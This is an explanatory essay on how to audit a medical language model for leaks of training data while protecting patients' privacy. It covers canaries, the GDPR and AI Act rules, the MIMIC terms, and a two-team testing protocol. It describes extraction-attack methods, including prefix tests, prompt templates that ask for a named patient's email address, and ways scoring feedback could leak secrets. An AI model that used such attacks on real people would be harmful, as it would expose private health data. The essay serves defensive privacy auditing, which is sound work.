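A table of counts can reveal a patient's diagnosis even if it contains no sentence from anybody's record. Suppose a table shows that one patient at a clinic is dependent on sedatives. A tester who knows that a colleague goes there, and has heard the colleague mention sleeping pills, can make a good guess at who the patient is. Two tables can reveal more than either does alone. If the clinic had three patients with HIV on Monday and four on Friday, and registered only one new patient in between, that patient probably has HIV. Larger counts can also reveal a diagnosis. If all six patients from one village have the same infection, anyone who knows that a particular villager is a patient there can infer that villager's diagnosis.

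Organisations often withhold small counts for this reason, but some extraction tests need them, including those that use the rare-code prompts of Tonekaboni and colleagues or the token-pair canaries. Adding random noise, the usual method in differential privacy, also makes small counts unreliable. For a single count with ε = 1, the standard noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a tester can't reliably distinguish one patient from none or two.

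A prompt can also reveal a statistic without stating it. Stibbe and colleagues ended each prompt at the first point where no other training patient had the same history. Anyone who knows this rule can tell from a prompt that the history fits at most one patient in the training data. A reader who already suspects whose history it is could use that to confirm the match.

### Canaries that require only the format

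Mitchell and colleagues avoid these problems by having a language model write canaries from a general description of the data. Under differential privacy, anything a tester calculates from private records counts towards the limit on how much the developer may reveal about those records, but a canary written from a description does not. Testers can also read and discuss invented canaries freely while they develop the audit.

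Testers can also repeat made-up canaries safely, which they need to do to measure how easily a secret leaks when it occurs several times. Repeating a real email in the training data would put its author at greater risk. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in the training run that produces the final model. The audit then covers the model that people will use, and the developer doesn't have to train a second one, but any added risk would also continue after the experiment. If the canary were a real patient's message copied ten times, the audit could cause a leak that would not otherwise have happened.

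Someone still has to know what the data looks like. Mitchell and colleagues wrote their instructions for the Enron emails and expect them to be easy to adapt to other data. At a clinic, for example, an employee who already handles the messages could describe them, so the tester would not have to read any.

### What the GDPR requires

Looking up a patient's message and pasting it into a prompt both count as processing under the GDPR, which defines the term broadly but has no rule about test prompts. The clinic therefore needs a lawful basis under Article 6, such as consent, a legal obligation, or a legitimate interest that the patients' own interests do not override. Legitimate interest is probably the easiest to argue for a leak test, since the patients also benefit from the test.

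Article 5 also sets out purpose limitation, which bars an organisation from using data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Under Recital 50, a compatible use needs no separate lawful basis.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied this principle to an ordinary software test in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure in April 2018, Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, then failed to delete the copy. Nearly 18 months later, an "ethical hacker" gained access to the data of about 322,000 people and sent the company a line from the test database as proof. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forint, about €248,000.

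The court held that a company may test with real customer data if the test is compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data. Correcting errors in Digi's subscriber database was closely linked to providing the service, and customers could reasonably expect it, though the court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges. Digi should still have deleted the copy once it finished testing, and the court considered it irrelevant that Digi had kept the data by oversight.

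This reasoning only partly supports a clinic. Checking a model for leaks protects the patients whose messages the model learned from, so the link is close. But judges must also consider the nature of the data, and the court saw no indication that Digi's data was sensitive. The clinic collected the messages to treat people, so training a model on them was already a second purpose, and Recital 50 assumes that the earlier processing was lawful. The law firm Bird & Bird suggests in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* that meeting one of the criteria for compatibility may be enough. That seems optimistic, because the court told judges to consider all the criteria and the circumstances of the case.

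Processing health data also requires one of the exceptions in Article 9, which include explicit consent, scientific research, and a substantial public interest with a basis in law. A legitimate interest is not one of them. Whether a clinic's routine leak test fits any of these exceptions may depend on national legislation.

The GDPR gives researchers more freedom to reuse personal data. Article 5 treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose and allows longer storage, provided that the researchers follow Article 89. That article requires safeguards, above all for data minimisation, and mentions pseudonymisation as one of them. If researchers can achieve their purpose without identifying anyone, they must. A university team studying memorisation has a stronger claim to these rules than a company checking a product before its release.

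Data minimisation, which limits any use of personal data to what the purpose requires, applies most directly to the wording of a prompt. If the tester wants to know what an acquaintance could extract, the prompt needs a name and perhaps a city, and copying the rest of the message is hard to justify. If the attacker is a research partner who has the redacted file, the tester needs that file, but not the original, to write the prompts.

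Article 32, by contrast, supports extraction testing, because it calls for organisations to test regularly whether their security measures work. A clinic that has never tried to extract anything from its model will struggle to show that the model is safe. But the article does not require testers to use real records as prompts, and a clinic that uses them should be able to explain why a less intrusive prompt would not have answered the question.

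### The AI Act's exception for bias tests

The EU's AI Act expressly permits some tests with sensitive data, including health data, but only to detect and correct bias. The permission originally applied only to providers of high-risk AI systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that provide or use other AI systems and models. Article 4a does not authorise a test of whether a model reveals patients' email addresses, because the purpose of that test is not to detect or correct bias.

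A privacy test might qualify if the clinic suspected that its model leaked more about patients from one ethnic group, because the clinic could argue that it was looking for a bias that affects fundamental rights. Even then, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* sets strict conditions. The clinic may use sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It may not give other parties access, which would make it hard to hire an outside auditor, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, if not sooner.

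Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR unaffected except through Articles 4a and 59. Article 59 concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which organisations develop AI under official supervision. A hospital might be able to test certain public-interest systems on real records in a sandbox. Member states must have one running by 2 August 2027. The Act exempts AI built solely for scientific research from its own rules, but researchers must still comply with the GDPR.

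### The terms for MIMIC

Many studies of medical models use MIMIC, a de-identified collection of hospital records, to avoid having to obtain them from a clinic. PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC, requires researchers to sign an agreement not to try to identify any person or institution in the data, not to share access, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. They must also report the location of anything they find that might identify a patient.

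The agreement doesn't specifically forbid using a record as a prompt. A researcher can give a model the first 50 codes of a MIMIC record and check whether it produces the rest, because this doesn't involve finding out who the patient is. But the agreement rules out targeted attacks on real, named patients. For example, a researcher may not try to find a neighbour's record by prompting the model with what they know about her, if she was once treated at the hospital the records came from. Testers can use invented names instead, as Lehman and colleagues did.

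The restrictions also apply to datasets and models made from the data. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tell researchers to treat these as sensitive and to share them on PhysioNet under the same agreement. A file of prompts cut from MIMIC records would presumably count as a derived dataset.

PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says that the MIMIC data use agreement prohibits sending the data to third parties through online services. It allows services that don't retain the data, train on it or have humans review it, but strongly recommends running models locally. A tester therefore can't paste MIMIC notes into an ordinary chatbot to see whether it completes them. Using a commercial model to judge outputs that contain MIMIC text raises the same problem.

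### Safeguards in published research

Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly for ethical reasons. OpenAI had released the model and trained it on public web pages, so any training data the researchers extracted was already public. They still did not regard the results as harmless. GPT-2 produced the full contact details of a person who had posted them online for a software project, and a model could give those details to a stranger in an unrelated conversation. The researchers describe this as a breach of contextual integrity, a view of privacy in which information should stay within the context in which people shared it.

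The researchers masked personal identifiers in the paper, got permission from the person in the example before publishing it, and reported their findings to OpenAI. They acknowledge that masking is incomplete protection, because anyone who reads about the attack can run it and recover the details. Telling the developer first, as Nasr and colleagues did with ChatGPT, gives the company time to block an attack on an online service, but it can't help with model weights that people have already downloaded.

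Contextual integrity is also a reason for caution about the Enron emails. Mitchell and colleagues chose them because they are one of the few public datasets that were once private, which makes them a realistic substitute for sensitive data. But the senders were writing to colleagues and friends, and researchers now use their names in prompts that ask for tax numbers and medical records.

Furukawa and Oprea object on scientific grounds to fine-tuning on such collections. If the emails were already in the model's initial training data, fine-tuning may only make previously memorized text easier to extract. They also consider such collections unrepresentative of the data that companies use to fine-tune models for a particular task, in which personal details appear only incidentally.

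### Do testers need real records?

The best argument for using real records is that only they show the risk to real people. Invented records reflect their author's assumptions. Somebody inventing a clinic's messages would probably not copy one patient's signature into 50 replies, yet this kind of repetition made some Enron addresses far easier to extract than others. Invented records also can't replace real ones when a developer has to satisfy the EDPB, whose standard applies to every individual in the training data.

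This is a good reason to choose real patients as targets and to check the model's answers against their records, but a much weaker reason to put the records into the prompts. If a model was trained on the real messages, any effect of the repeated signature is already in its weights, so a tester asking for Doreen Pask's email address needs to include only her name in the prompt.

Verbatim prompts have one good use inside the clinic, which is to find memorised messages. A program can run the standard prefix test on every message without anyone reading the text. The clinic can then remove the memorised messages before retraining the model, or try to extract the same details with weaker prompts. It should not report the number of matches as a measure of the risk from outsiders.

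### Separating the roles

The GPT-2 study used this separation. Carlini and colleagues sent all their candidate texts to OpenAI, whose staff searched the training data for matching short sequences. For some texts, the staff also counted the exact number of occurrences.

A clinic could divide the work in a similar way between a prompt team and a data team:

1. Both teams agree on a written attacker profile. It might describe an acquaintance who knows a patient's name, city and rough complaint, uses the public chat window, can send 200 queries about each patient and may submit five guesses. They date the document and do not change it after seeing results.
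2. The prompt team, which has no access to the messages, writes templates such as "The email address of [name], who lives in [city], is". It also writes a program to rank the model's answers, and practises on a model trained on synthetic records.
3. The data team fills in the templates on its own computers. It uses real patients from the training data and an equal number of comparable patients whose messages the clinic kept out of training. It makes the details as vague as the profile requires, so "numbness in the left hand since March" becomes "a problem with her hand".
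4. The prompt team's program queries the model on those computers and fixes its five guesses for each person before anyone looks up the answers.
5. The data team compares the guesses with the real addresses and returns only two totals, one for each group.

Suppose each group has 300 people and the attack finds the right address for 24 of the training patients and 6 of the others. The attacker in the profile could then expose about 8 per cent of the patients in the training data. About 6 percentage points of that would come from training on their messages, and the rest from guesses that would have been right without that training.

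The data team returns totals because a separate verdict on each patient would let the prompt team extract secrets from the scoring instead of from the model. Seventy years contain about 25,600 dates of birth. If the prompt team could submit a list of any length and learn whether a patient's date was on it, it could halve the possibilities each time and find the date in at most 15 rounds. Totals can reveal the same information if the prompt team changes its guesses for one person and asks for a new score, so the teams should limit the number of rounds in advance.

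Some feedback is useful, since a real attacker would also improve a prompt that failed. The data team can give feedback on results from a practice group of patients and keep a second group for one final run. The second group prevents the prompt team from reporting a prompt that worked only by luck. If the final run exposes a patient, the data team should investigate, because it already has access to the record and the clinic may need to warn the patient.

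The arrangement can make the simulated attacker too weak, because the prompt team sees no answers from the real model. A real attacker reads the answers and may notice, for example, that the model always replies in the format of a letter. One member of the team could read some of the answers under a duty of confidentiality, without being given the correct values, but might then see a real patient's details.

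A small clinic may not have enough staff for two teams. It can still write and date its prompts before anyone opens the records, and have a program do the scoring.
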